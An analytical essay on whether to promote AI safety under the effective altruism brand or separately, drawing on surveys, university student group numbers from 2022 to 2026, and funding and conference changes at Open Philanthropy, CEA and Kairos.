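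Asked to compare equally talented people, a majority of the experts thought that engaging with EA generally made someone's AI safety work better. They credited EA with sounder reasoning, sensible priorities and a willingness to take risks seriously. The 14 numerical answers averaged 4.9, where 4 appears to have been neutral. The experts also complained that EA sometimes steered promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work, and that it could seem like a cult. They split evenly on whether people outside EA who did important AI safety work viewed the movement favourably, and those answers averaged 4.0.

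Justen and colleagues acknowledged that CEA was more likely to know experts who thought well of EA. Because the group was probably friendlier to EA than the field as a whole, its praise is less informative, but its majority in favour of dropping the brand is more informative.

The experts' hiring needs may help explain their view of the brand. They most wanted to reach information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. Many also wanted senior people and policymakers. People with established careers have more to lose from an embarrassing association than first-year students do, and less need for a community.

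### How much the name weighs on AI safety

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some of the directors had ties to EA, and critics in the technology industry blamed the movement for what they saw as an attempt to wreck a successful company. In 2024, EA met hostility from the political right over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The left was already criticizing EA for its association with billionaires.

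These later attacks complicate the argument that EA's name is a burden on AI safety. FTX was a financial scandal, and a different name might have kept AI safety groups clear of it. But people who were angry about Altman's dismissal or SB 1047 objected to what they saw as interference with AI, and they would probably dislike an AI safety group whatever it was called. In both cases, work on AI also made EA more controversial, which could hurt EA fundraising for malaria nets. Some of the leaders surveyed in August had already warned that confusing EA with AI safety could harm both.

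The OpenAI affair troubled members less than FTX did. *Updates on community health survey results* covers a survey that opened less than a month after Altman's return. Among respondents who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 4% named OpenAI as a very important reason, about a third as many as named FTX.

The argument over names had run for years with hardly any data, so Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies, described in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (2024). In one, about 1,200 British adults read names and short descriptions and rated how much they liked each, from 1 to 7. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65, effective altruism about the same, and longtermism 4.75, the lowest. Rethink Priorities estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 61% would rate it above effective giving.

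Global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety were also the topics people most wanted to learn about. So recruiters probably lose nothing with the general public by leading with AI, and may gain a little. But the advantage over EA is modest, and the results are from a pilot. Respondents rated every item side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences, whereas a student passing a stall sees only one name. Someone who likes a description also may not turn up every week for eight weeks.

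The experiment also can't separate the name from the subject, because people read both together. In an earlier study, about 2,100 American adults saw the name alone, the description alone or both. Most names did worse alone than with a description, largely because more people gave neutral answers when they saw only the name. Longtermism did poorly in all three conditions, so the word was not its only problem. "Effective altruism" did better with a description, which suggests that some of its weakness was unfamiliarity. An introductory talk can fix unfamiliarity, but it can't do much about the damage from a scandal.

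### Two kinds of concealment

Dropping the EA name can also damage trust if people later feel that someone hid it from them. A student might join an AI safety reading group that never mentions EA, then read in a newspaper a year later that the group's main funder came out of EA, that its organisers met through EA and that many of the jobs it recommends are at organisations with the same background. The student may start to doubt the reading list, even though none of this makes it wrong, and may trust the organisers less than if they had explained the connection in the first week.

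As Zabel had warned, EA outreach can mislead people in the opposite way, by presenting itself as an open inquiry when its funders mainly want AI safety workers. In the 2023 working group, six of the eight members agreed that a significant part of EA outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk, two disagreed, and one was neutral.

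Specialised outreach therefore solves one honesty problem but makes the other more likely. Groups can easily fix both by telling people early who is paying and what they hope to achieve. An AI safety group can leave EA out of its curriculum because students don't need it to understand the risks, and still be truthful on its website and in person about where its money comes from.

Some of the leaders surveyed in August similarly wanted projects to be clear about whether they were promoting EA's principles or AI safety, however the two ended up dividing the work. One respondent thought EA should own its history, including FTX, and didn't want people moving to AI safety just to get away from that history.

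In the comments on the 2024 follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities argued that although the term "EA" might be tarnished, promoting EA ideas piecemeal under many names gave up the benefits of one established brand. Someone who likes a talk on high-impact careers may never learn that the same ideas apply to their donations. That loss matters to a funder with several causes, but hardly at all to one who only wants AI safety researchers.

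### Brand or trust

MacAskill argued in 2025 that EA had thought too much about its image since FTX. He accepted that this was understandable at first and didn't claim to know what the right decisions had been during the crisis. But he thought it had gone on too long and had done little for EA's image. The main results he saw from a couple of years of talk about improving the brand were quieter online discussion and a growing belief that EA was finished.

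He also thought image management was bad for EA's thinking, because a group that puts its brand before the truth will tend to focus on the wrong problems. And since EA was going to be controversial whatever it did, a bit more controversy would do it less harm than before. He therefore wanted experienced people to talk openly about EA and their connection to it, while choosing their words with care and respect for the listener.

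This argument applies better to EA than to AI safety organisations that work with it. EA may have little reputation left to protect with some audiences, but a research group trying to advise both parties in Washington could still have a lot. If an EA leader starts a public row, that group's reputation may suffer too, even though it had no say. His argument does weaken the case for hiding links to EA, because if critics will find and use those links anyway, hiding them creates a second scandal.

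In 2026, a former fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, who had earlier worked on CEA's groups team, criticised CEA's strategy for treating FTX largely as damage to a brand, to be repaired with better stories and more positive messages. The critic argued that EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so the scandal had happened inside EA as well as to it. People therefore had some reason to lose trust in those leaders, and good communications would not give them a reason to regain it. That would take better governance, more openness and some way of holding people to account.

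The survey of December 2022 supports this diagnosis among members, far more of whom had doubts about EA's organisations than about its principles. The follow-up a year later found trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy slightly lower still, and 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it had, while 26% didn't. One commenter on CEA's 2023 summary blamed the silence of various leaders after the collapse, for which they had cited legal reasons. The commenter couldn't think of any major change proposed or made in the following six months.

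EA's leaders had named many of the same remedies. Seven of those surveyed in August 2023 mentioned better governance, including more varied funding and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and five wanted closer vetting of leaders and funders. CEA's parent organisation, Effective Ventures, later published its reflections on the crisis. The 2026 critic considered these reflections valuable but too small a part of the response.

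If the critic is right, a new name gives AI safety groups only limited protection. A student group can avoid the associations of "EA" by calling itself something else, but it still depends on the judgement of its funders, advisers and board. If those are the same people who misjudged Bankman-Fried, the group still has the problem that worried members most. A funder could reduce that risk for both kinds of outreach by paying for independent boards and safe ways to report misconduct, and by making sure grantees have other sources of money.

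## Student groups at the same universities, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, students at several leading universities could join an EA group, an AI safety group or both. Their choices test the two kinds of outreach better than polls about names do.

The best-known comparison comes from Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who ran Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MIT AI Alignment and run programmes for the Harvard AI Safety Team. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), he argued that extra resources should now go to AI safety groups rather than EA community building ("CB"), though he wanted EA groups to continue.

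Jeyapragasan's main evidence was that MIT students submitted about five times as many applications to AI safety programmes as to EA ones, after similar outreach. The ratio was higher still among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen winners and top performers in international competitions, such as maths and science olympiads, took part in AI safety programmes, as did students with significant research experience, but very few such people took part in EA programmes. Graduate students and professors also got more involved with the AI safety groups. He thought Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same pattern, with slightly lower ratios.

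A commenter at Carnegie Mellon had also seen a lot of interest in AI safety, with little overlap between the people at AI safety events and those at EA events. That fits what organisers at Stanford and Georgia Tech had seen in 2022.

Jeyapragasan didn't think these students would miss EA's way of thinking entirely. People in AI safety still have to choose between research, policy and other work. His impression, held with low confidence, was that the most involved students were asking how they could reduce the risk most rather than which problem was most interesting. But he admitted that the AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and that teaching it there felt slightly unnatural.

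### What else differed between the groups

The fivefold figure comes from one organiser, who didn't publish the numbers behind it. It also measures applications, which are only an early step toward a career.

The AI safety groups also had unusual resources. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports that in their first full semester, several organisers worked on the groups nearly full-time and more than a dozen gave over ten hours a week. Almost all the discussion leaders had done AI safety research. The Harvard group had its own office, and 85 people attended the two retreats. Funding continued with a $1.17 million grant for the two groups' operating costs, recorded in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024). "Similar outreach" may therefore mean sending a similar number of emails, even though the emails offered very different things.

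The course's recruiting methods help explain why competition winners joined. The organisers advertised to advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends, so an olympiad medallist was quite likely to hear about the course from another medallist. They also presented AI alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that happened to be important. An EA group could recruit through the same friendships, but it has less to offer someone looking for a technical puzzle.

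The AI safety groups probably attracted stronger technical students than the effective altruism groups, though the organisers' choice of where to look may have exaggerated the difference. Competition results are a poorer guide to who will be good at policy or management, and by 2026 Kairos thought AI safety had a bigger shortage of generalists than of researchers.

Rising public interest in AI explains only some of the early success. FTX's collapse and the release of ChatGPT can't account for the autumn 2022 applications, which came in before either event. Both could have affected the spring, which Jeyapragasan's ratio includes because it covers the whole year. He also saw that publicity could make the groups less useful, because more students would learn about AI safety without them.

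The success with graduate students may be hard to repeat. In *AI safety university organizing* (2024), organisers from 13 AI safety groups were very confident that graduate students were generally hard to engage, especially for groups that didn't already have some. Most of the discussion leaders at Harvard and MIT were doctoral students. But there are exceptions elsewhere, such as a new group in Buenos Aires where a physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular.

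### Reworking the fivefold figure

The Harvard and MIT groups ran their introductory course together in autumn 2022. Over 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 (26% of applicants and 46% of those who enrolled) were still attending near the end of the semester. The dropout rate was significantly higher at MIT, and the organisers suspected that the lack of an office, a later start and fewer groups of friends joining together had hurt the sections there. Two small courses on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants.

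Jeyapragasan gives no matching figures for EA programmes. A group with few applicants can accept most of them, which by itself raises the share who persist. One commenter on his post argued that people who join EA often devote much of their lives to it for a long time. The commenter added that nobody yet knew whether AI safety groups would inspire the same commitment.

A funder also needs to know how many of the people who stayed would have found the field anyway. *Why EA Community building*, a companion case from CEA's groups team, accepted that an EA group achieves less by recruiting someone whom a nearby AI safety group is already trying to reach. The same is true in reverse, and both kinds of group also achieve less by recruiting people whom news coverage or a professor would have drawn in.

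The table shows how these two adjustments change the fivefold figure. It assumes 100 applications to an AI safety group and 20 to an EA group, and the percentages are invented.

| Applicants who persist (AI safety / EA) | Of these, share who would not have got involved otherwise (AI safety / EA) | People gained (AI safety / EA) | AI safety gain divided by EA gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 25 / 5 | 5 |
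| 25% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 12.5 / 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% / 50% | 30% / 60% | 7.5 / 6 | 1.25 |
| 25% / 75% | 20% / 60% | 5 / 9 | 0.6 |

The EA group comes out ahead only in the last row, where its applicants are three times as likely to persist and three times as likely to need the group. For a funder who cares only about AI risk, the AI safety group still comes out ahead in that row if most of the EA group's recruits choose other causes. If a third of the EA group's recruits and all of the AI safety group's recruits go into AI safety, the last row becomes 5 to 3 in favour of the AI safety group.

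Higher costs could cancel that advantage. An AI safety group with an office and nearly full-time staff might well cost three times as much as a volunteer EA group, which would cut its lead per dollar to a third. Graduates who go on to build more capable AI would reduce that lead further.

EA recruits may be more likely to follow through. The organisers West heard from found that these recruits were over-represented among members who went on to AI safety careers. Jeyapragasan said that many of the people he expected to do the most good had come to AI through EA and would not have joined an AI safety group at first, though few of them had one to join.

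On these numbers, the AI safety group probably still brings more people into AI safety from a campus like MIT, but at a ratio much lower than five to one. Its lead per dollar depends mostly on costs that neither kind of group has published in comparable form.

### McCurdy's reply

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's support for university groups, wrote a companion piece in June 2023 for organisers wondering whether to switch. She thought both kinds of group could be very valuable and was fairly confused about which was better. Jeyapragasan had argued for AI safety groups, so McCurdy focused on reasons an organiser might not start one.

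Much depended on the organiser. Someone who runs an excellent EA group may not be good at running an AI safety group, which requires a solid grasp of the subject, real interest in it and some credibility with academics. EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety, and an excellent one might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. An organiser who stays with EA might also find a member better suited to starting an AI safety group. McCurdy didn't want to overstate this, because people can learn the subject and much of the work is sending emails and booking rooms.

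She also pointed to EA groups' longer record. Almost everyone at a recent summit for organisers of university groups had been influenced by an EA group, which is unsurprising given who was invited. A 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks is better evidence. It found that university groups were the most common influence on their careers. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites the survey in favour of AI safety groups, but those groups were so new in 2023 that EA groups must deserve most of the credit.

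The AI safety success stories, by contrast, came from year-old or so groups at top universities, with a lot of money and unusually talented and committed organisers. McCurdy doubted that they would all last once new students took over, or that groups elsewhere would do as well.

If AI safety groups did spread, they might crowd out EA groups. EA groups had themselves replaced almost all the university student groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. An organiser who wanted both EA and AI safety groups to exist might therefore need to protect the EA group deliberately. *Why EA Community building* similarly argued that if all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other would become irrelevant or disappear.

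McCurdy gave two reasons for wanting EA groups to survive. First, the community's view of what it needed most had changed quickly before and might change again, though she accepted that many successful movements had focused on one problem. Second, EA groups taught careful reasoning, which she thought AI safety courses were less likely to include. She didn't think EA groups were superb at teaching it, which made her more worried about groups that barely taught it.

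Jeyapragasan had admitted much the same about AI safety groups, so the concern is credible. But EA groups have problems with reasoning too. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of Columbia's EA group criticised poor habits of thought in university groups and called their retreats potentially manipulative. The evidence came mostly from Columbia, and partly from conversations with organisers at other selective American universities.

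McCurdy also worried that overconfident students could irritate professors and damage the field's credibility. She ranked as her weakest objection that a student society might be the wrong way to find the people AI safety needed. A talent search might be better at finding theorists, doctoral programmes at finding senior researchers, and consulting networks at finding project managers. She thought EA was closer to a way of life than AI safety was, so its members needed a community more. She thought the Harvard and MIT groups made more sense than an ordinary student society because they ran research programmes.

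### Which groups lasted

AI safety groups multiplied after 2022. No source counts both effective altruism and AI safety groups the same way each year, so the figures below show the direction of change better than its exact size.

| | EA university groups | AI safety university groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 80 worldwide | 16 groups with significant AI safety activities, and about 30 by November |
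| Autumn 2024 | 66 accepted for CEA's mentoring | About 70 worldwide |
| Autumn 2025 | No comparable count | 51 universities in Kairos's Pathfinder programme |

The 2022 figures come from *AI safety university groups* (2022). Most of the 16 groups were really EA groups running a course on AI, so the two kinds of outreach often shared organisers then. CEA's figure of 66 covers only the groups it accepted for mentoring in autumn 2024, and there were presumably others that didn't apply. Kairos likewise counts only the universities in its own programme.

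By 2024 many AI safety groups had split off from EA groups and were becoming more independent. At a workshop that August, organisers disagreed about how actively to distance themselves from EA. Some feared that the EA name would put off AI safety members, and vice versa, while others valued the motivation that EA provided. They voted nine to three and a half against holding joint social events with the campus EA group.

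Interest also spread beyond Harvard and MIT. AISI's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that Georgia Tech's group received more than 160 applications for its introductory course in one year, enough for 16 discussion groups of six to eight students. The Harvard group has had over 100 applicants for a policy course and accepted about half, according to AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*. Core membership is much smaller. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and that about 50 other students were taking its course.

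McCurdy's doubts that the groups would survive were partly right. The Harvard and MIT groups have lasted and run weekend retreats together every semester. But in July 2026, Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Their list of strong universities without one includes the University of Southern California, where students had started a group in 2022, and New York University, where the EA group had run AI safety activities that year.

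The University of Pennsylvania, also on the list, had an AI safety group that was quite active until late 2024 and then lapsed. *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (2026) describes two second-year students trying to revive it, partly by regaining access to the old group's email and Slack accounts. The university's EA group was still active, and the students hoped to recruit from it.

Both kinds of group often fail because student organisers graduate. CEA said incomplete handovers regularly hinder EA groups, and the AI safety organisers surveyed in 2024 called succession a significant challenge. Penn's AI safety group lapsed while interest in AI was rising, so a popular subject doesn't keep a group going without someone to run it.

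### Did AI safety groups displace EA groups?

The best evidence on displacement comes from ten top universities where CEA began giving EA organisers extra help in 2024: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. *Joris P's quick takes* reports that their EA groups received an average of 14 applications for introductory courses in autumn 2023, and two groups received none. The average rose to 32 in autumn 2024.

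The AI safety course at Harvard and MIT drew about 115 applications per university in autumn 2022, roughly eight times the EA average for 2023 and 3.6 times the average for 2024. The years and universities differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Jeyapragasan's fivefold figure wasn't a fluke and that the gap depends a lot on how much effort goes into the EA groups.

Stanford looks most like a case of an AI safety group displacing an EA group. Its EA organisers split off an AI safety group in 2022, and in 2025 CEA was reviving the EA group. But FTX also collapsed in 2022, a CEA programme for campus organisers ended that year, and the founding organisers would have graduated anyway. Any of these could have weakened the EA group. Stanford EA now offers reading groups, mentoring and career programmes again.

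Li and colleagues report that the EA groups in CEA's pilot, which gave organisers extra mentoring, produced 235 graduates of introductory courses in 2025, up from 113 in 2024, while their highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84. The mentoring should have achieved little if AI safety groups had taken most of the students who would otherwise have joined EA groups. CEA had no comparison group, and groups that start near zero have little room to fall. Still, the growth fits the observation from Carnegie Mellon that the two kinds of group mostly attract different people. The groups probably compete more for organisers than for members.

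*College students* (Bluhm, 2026) reported that an online summer course run by Princeton's EA group drew over 130 sign-ups, enough for 14 discussion groups. Harvard and MIT were trying the same approach. Yale's EA group had tried a summer course in 2025 and began the next academic year noticeably stronger than many others. These courses reach new students before they arrive on campus, when no other clubs are competing for their time. Sign-ups are weaker evidence than attendance, but they show that an EA group can attract interest on the scale of the larger AI safety groups.

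Bluhm also had advice for students whose EA group had been "dead for a while", so some groups had evidently closed. Nobody seems to have counted how many or found out why.

Some of the groups that survived have changed what they do. MIT's club for doing good now calls itself Impact MIT. Its *Future Fellowship* describes a seven-week course in which effective altruism is one topic alongside philosophy, AI, biotechnology, global health and economics. Effective Altruism UW–Madison, where students can still compare causes, advertised only its introductory course for the semester and pointed students to separate groups for work on AI safety, biosecurity and animal advocacy.

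That is close to what McCurdy had hoped for in 2023, when she made what she called an extremely rough guess at how student groups should look in one to two years. The five to fifteen best universities for AI would have well-run AI safety groups with part-time or full-time organisers, who would work with academics and train students in useful skills. The same universities would have EA groups where people who cared deeply about the world could compare causes. These EA groups would have high standards of reasoning and wouldn't try to recruit as many people as possible. Members who left to work on one cause would keep in touch, in case their priorities changed. Students elsewhere would keep founding EA groups with CEA's help.

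By 2025 the AI safety half of this picture was in place at Harvard and MIT, and smaller groups had spread to far more universities than she had listed. Coverage of the top universities was still uneven, as Penn shows. The EA half took longer, since two of the ten leading groups had no applicants for their courses in autumn 2023 and Stanford's group had to be revived.

CEA's plan for the ten universities kept McCurdy's division of labour. In *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, Joris, McCurdy and Dial (2024) wanted EA groups to be places where students could test their ideas and change their minds, alongside the cause-specific groups already thriving on many campuses. But the plan emphasised growth more than her sketch had. By the 2026–27 academic year, each group was meant to have at least 50 students complete its introductory course and at least eight new highly engaged people taking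 significant action because of EA principles. If all ten groups met the first target, at least 500 students would complete the course each year, more than twice as many as in the pilot groups in 2025.

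## 2024: Open Philanthropy and CEA change what they offer

CEA's plan for the ten leading universities was part of a wider reorganisation. Between late 2023 and 2025, Open Philanthropy and CEA decided who would pay for EA groups, who would look after AI safety groups, and whether EA's main conferences should stay open to every cause. Most of the leaders who answered the 2023 surveys had wanted AI safety outreach to be separate from EA while EA outreach continued. That is roughly what happened with student groups, but CEA tried separation only once for conferences before going back to its earlier approach.

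### A new name for the funding team

In March 2022, the Open Philanthropy team that funds most of this outreach called itself the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. It also went by Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). By late 2023 it had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a name that refers to dangers rather than to enlarging a community. On the team's page, Open Philanthropy said the team aimed to get more people to work on preventing catastrophes that could endanger billions, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity.

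FTX's collapse can't fully explain the change, because the team was considering more AI safety outreach eight months before it. *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) listed such outreach among the areas the team might fund next, along with community building around careful reasoning, opportunities to discuss EA outside its main hubs, and advertising for good writing on EA ideas.

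On 13 August 2024, the team replaced its 2021 invitation for outreach proposals with two new ones. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Rose and Bergal asked for almost anything that would bring people into work on AI risk, support those already there or improve public discussion of it, including career advice and shared offices. They thought programmes on information security and on governing access to computing power might be especially neglected. In CEA's 2023 survey, information security specialists were the recruits AI safety experts had most wanted. Rose and Bergal suggested, among other things, a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and an online course for software engineers who want to protect advanced AI systems from theft or tampering. Few of these people would have come across an introductory EA course.

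The other call covered EA, biosecurity, forecasting and several other subjects. It was open only to programmes and events, so someone who wanted to make a podcast about EA had to use the team's general application form. Rose and Bergal's examples of what they had funded included EA Global and Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students interested in existential risk.

Rose and Bergal also told applicants that their choice of call was unlikely to affect the result. The two calls are therefore better evidence of which projects the team hoped to attract than of which it would turn down.

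### University groups get separate funders

CEA ran the funding for EA university groups until 2022, when Open Philanthropy set up its own University Organizer Fellowship, which paid for groups' expenses and organisers' time. The EA Infrastructure Fund also stopped taking applications from university groups. According to the fund's announcement, Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68% of applicants at the time, and the fund just under 85%.

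On 10 December, Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that from the new year EA groups would again have to apply to CEA, while AI safety groups could keep applying to Open Philanthropy. At the same time, Open Philanthropy would stop paying undergraduates to run groups of any kind. The table shows what each kind of group could apply for at the start of 2025.

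| | EA groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Food, retreats, posters and similar expenses | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| Pay for part-time undergraduate organisers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Pay for part-time graduate organisers | Nobody | Open Philanthropy |
| Pay for full-time organisers | CEA, by arrangement | Open Philanthropy, for non-students |

Rose's reasons were mostly administrative. The team's work had grown, small grants to student groups took a lot of attention, and its main donor, Good Ventures, wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. CEA already mentored EA organisers and met them at retreats, so it knew far more about them. Rose called Open Philanthropy an okay home for the programme but not one that could become excellent, and said Good Ventures was not giving up on EA groups. The announcement also said neither change reflected a lower opinion of student groups, which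 Open Philanthropy's evaluations suggested were often very effective at moving graduates into useful jobs.

The new terms still favoured AI safety groups slightly. An AI safety group could pay a doctoral student to lead discussions, but an EA group at the same university had to find a volunteer. This mattered because doctoral students had led most of the discussions in the early Harvard and MIT courses. The difference seems to have been partly accidental. Rose's original post ended stipends for all students, and a correction six weeks later restored them for graduate students in groups outside EA, on the grounds that their time is worth more and that paying them is less unusual.

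CEA also set amounts for particular items, whereas Open Philanthropy had let groups spend their expense grants as they liked. CEA's *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (2024) reports that 52 groups received a total of $122,077 from August 2023 to June 2024, or about $2,350 each. CEA expected to make more of these grants once Open Philanthropy stopped.

### Whether to pay student organisers

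Most of the argument after Rose's announcement was about the stipends. Open Philanthropy had surveyed the organisers it paid and found that stipends made them more motivated, more effective by their own account and willing to work longer hours. Some would not have organised a group without the money. But organisers also reported that other students often disliked the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning them. Rose thought that organisers, who were already asking students to consider unusual ideas, shouldn't also have to defend being paid.

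Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, thought dropping the stipends was a mistake. If they were good value, dropping them to look frugal would waste money. It would also be awkward for organisers to explain, because a club that teaches people to ignore convention and fund whatever works would be rejecting something effective because it looked odd. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Habryka had assumed his conclusion. Open Philanthropy had weighed the damage to a group's reputation and judged that stipends weren't worth it overall.

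Another commenter, David T, pointed out that paid organisers can do more work without being better value, and rough arithmetic supports him. American undergraduates received $21 to $27 an hour, according to rates quoted in the same discussion. Ten hours a week for a 30-week academic year would cost $6,300 to $8,100, about three times CEA's average expense grant. A group with one paid organiser and average expenses would therefore cost about four times as much as the same group run by a volunteer. It would have to achieve about four times as much to be worth the extra money, and Open Philanthropy had described the benefit of stipends as real but not enormous.

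That calculation fails where the alternative is no group. In a comment on CEA's companion post, an organiser named Weronika wrote that she ran her group alone and that without her grant she would probably have had to take a job. She feared that only well-off students would be able to lead groups. Another commenter cited surveys in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates and 43% of full-time American students had paid work. Someone else guessed that few of the organisers who applied had done so because they needed the money. CEA's university team agreed that the number who needed it mattered and planned to find out. In the meantime, it had no system for paying part-time organisers.

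One suggestion was to keep stipends for students with financial need, at the wage their university normally pays. That would have dealt with much of the embarrassment and unfairness, though someone would have had to check applicants' finances.

### From CEA's pilot to Kairos

CEA had also been supporting AI safety groups, largely because nobody else specialised in doing so. For two semesters, it let their organisers join its Organiser Support Programme, which offers three weeks of mentoring before term and often continues through the semester. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) then set out a plan to turn this pilot into an independent organisation.

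The main reason was that AI safety groups needed different help. They had to teach technical skills, explain themselves to different audiences and keep up with a fast-changing field. Covarrubias also thought a separate name was important for reaching organisers outside EA, because the mentoring programme still had a strong EA identity. *CEA seeks co-founder for AI safety group support spin-off*, published in April 2024, added that AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups' methods, not all of which suited them. The spin-off would also let CEA concentrate on EA.

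Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz left CEA at the start of August 2024 to form Kairos. Its first independent mentoring round included 35 organisers from 31 groups, about half as many groups as CEA's programme included that autumn. In October, Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 to advise and train AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*, which reproduces the grant record.

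Open Philanthropy closed its university programme altogether in 2025 and asked Kairos to fund most AI safety groups as well as mentor them. Open Philanthropy said it hadn't previously had a clear candidate for the job. Kairos combined the money and the mentoring in its Pathfinder Fellowship, which gave each group an initial $500 and then paid for a budget that organisers drew up with their mentors. The amounts and the standard for admission stayed roughly the same. When EA groups asked Kairos for money, it sent them to CEA. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work.

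In 2023, an EA NYC organiser had warned that building everything for AI safety from scratch would be wasteful. CEA and Open Philanthropy mostly avoided this for university groups. Kairos began with staff from CEA, and Covarrubias planned to copy CEA's system for choosing and matching participants and to bring over as many of its mentors as possible. EA groups returned to the organisation that had funded them before 2022.

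Splitting the work still created duplication, since two organisations now ran similar mentoring programmes. CEA had merged two of its own programmes in late 2023 to reduce this kind of overlap. The transfers also involved only university groups, so they made no use of what city groups such as EA NYC had learned.

### A conference on catastrophic risks

CEA also tried the specialised conference the 2023 working group had recommended. EA Global: Bay Area ran from 2 to 4 February 2024, and its talks covered only AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and other catastrophic risks, and work that might reduce them.

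When CEA announced the event, the first reason it gave was funding. Most of the conference budget came from donors who prioritized catastrophic risks, and CEA had never raised much from donors focused on animals or global health. Most of the events team also leaned towards catastrophic risks. Finally, people working on AI safety already dominated the Bay Area conference, and some attendees from other fields had found few people to meet, so a clearer label would at least tell them what to expect.

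Several people objected. One organiser of an EA organisation thought other bodies should run specialised conferences, and that CEA would damage its central purpose by doing so. Another commenter's main objection was that an event using the EA Global name would leave out much of EA. An animal advocate favoured specialised conferences. The advocate already spent EA Global talking to other animal advocates, and thought the event was in effect three or four conferences in one building. The advocate expected smaller specialised meetings to make useful conversations more likely, and thought people who wanted to debate causes could do so with their local group.

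CEA kept the EA name because a new brand would be expensive and might not last. It also doubted that a conference on catastrophic risks in general would attract many people who wouldn't attend an EA Global. It was more hopeful about an event purely on AI safety, but said its staff lacked the expertise to run one alone.

The organisers planned for up to 1,000 people, and 820 came. The table gives the results from CEA's review, in which a connection means someone the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour.

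| Average per respondent | Bay Area 2024 | Bay Area 2023 | All EA Globals in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the event, out of 10 | 8.78 | 8.54 | 8.70 |
| New connections | 9.05 | 11.5 | 9.72 |
| Connections likely to help their work | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.09 |
| Meetings arranged through the conference app | 6.73 | 5.26 | 5.24 |

These differences are small and mixed, and only 184 attendees answered. A direct question gave a clearer result, with 37% rating the event more valuable than an ordinary EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable. The remaining 20% had never been to one. Some attendees complained that the event had too much about AI and too little about other risks.

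The specialised theme doesn't seem to have drawn many new people, though. About 90% of respondents thought they would probably have attended an ordinary EA Global instead. A couple of newcomers with more than 15 years of work experience had come because of the theme, and CEA noted that it might have lost similar people in other fields.

In late 2024, CEA dropped the format for the following February. CEA's *EAG Bay Area* (2025) gives two reasons: CEA wanted to concentrate on EA's principles, and most attendees would have come anyway. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people willing to attend either event may still get more out of one, and survey respondents with an opinion had preferred this format by more than four to one. The survey also couldn't reach people who would have gone to an AI safety conference but stayed away because of the EA Global name. Since CEA changed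 the theme but kept the name, the experiment provides very little evidence about how much the name mattered.

It may have mattered more in Washington. Asked why CEA didn't hold a conference there, the events team said some people working in the city feared one would draw unwanted attention to them, partly because EA had a bad reputation in certain political circles.

Cost gives little help in choosing between themes, because location affects it far more than subject does. The February event cost about $1,900 per attendee, while EA Globals averaged about $2,000 in 2023 and $1,600 in 2024. CEA's events update attributes the savings mainly to cheaper venues, less food and doing more of the production work itself. In 2024 CEA spent $800,000 on the venue and catering for about 1,400 people in London, less than half of what it had paid the year before for about 1,500. Regional EAGx conferences,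 which local organisers run with CEA's help, had a net cost of about $580 per attendee and slightly higher ratings.

CEA's large public conference went back to covering every cause, but CEA kept a separate event for people already working on existential risk. The Summit on Existential Security, a smaller gathering for researchers, funders and decision-makers, grew from 168 people in 2023 to 213 in 2024, and its average rating rose from 8.37 to 8.97. CEA planned to hold it again in 2025.

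### What principles-first meant

Zachary Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024. That August, he explained why CEA would stay principles-first, promoting four principles above any particular cause: caring about how many are helped, trying to see the truth even when it is unwelcome, helping people and animals impartially, and accepting that time and money spent on one thing can't go to another. He didn't think either EA outreach or specialised outreach was clearly better, and wanted the wider community to have both.

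He argued first that EA outreach could attract people who ask how to do more good with their career or donations, and who might never notice outreach about a single cause. Like McCurdy, he expected priorities to change again and wanted a community that could change with them. He also thought people from different causes could learn from each other. For example, AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners how to persuade companies to adopt voluntary standards.

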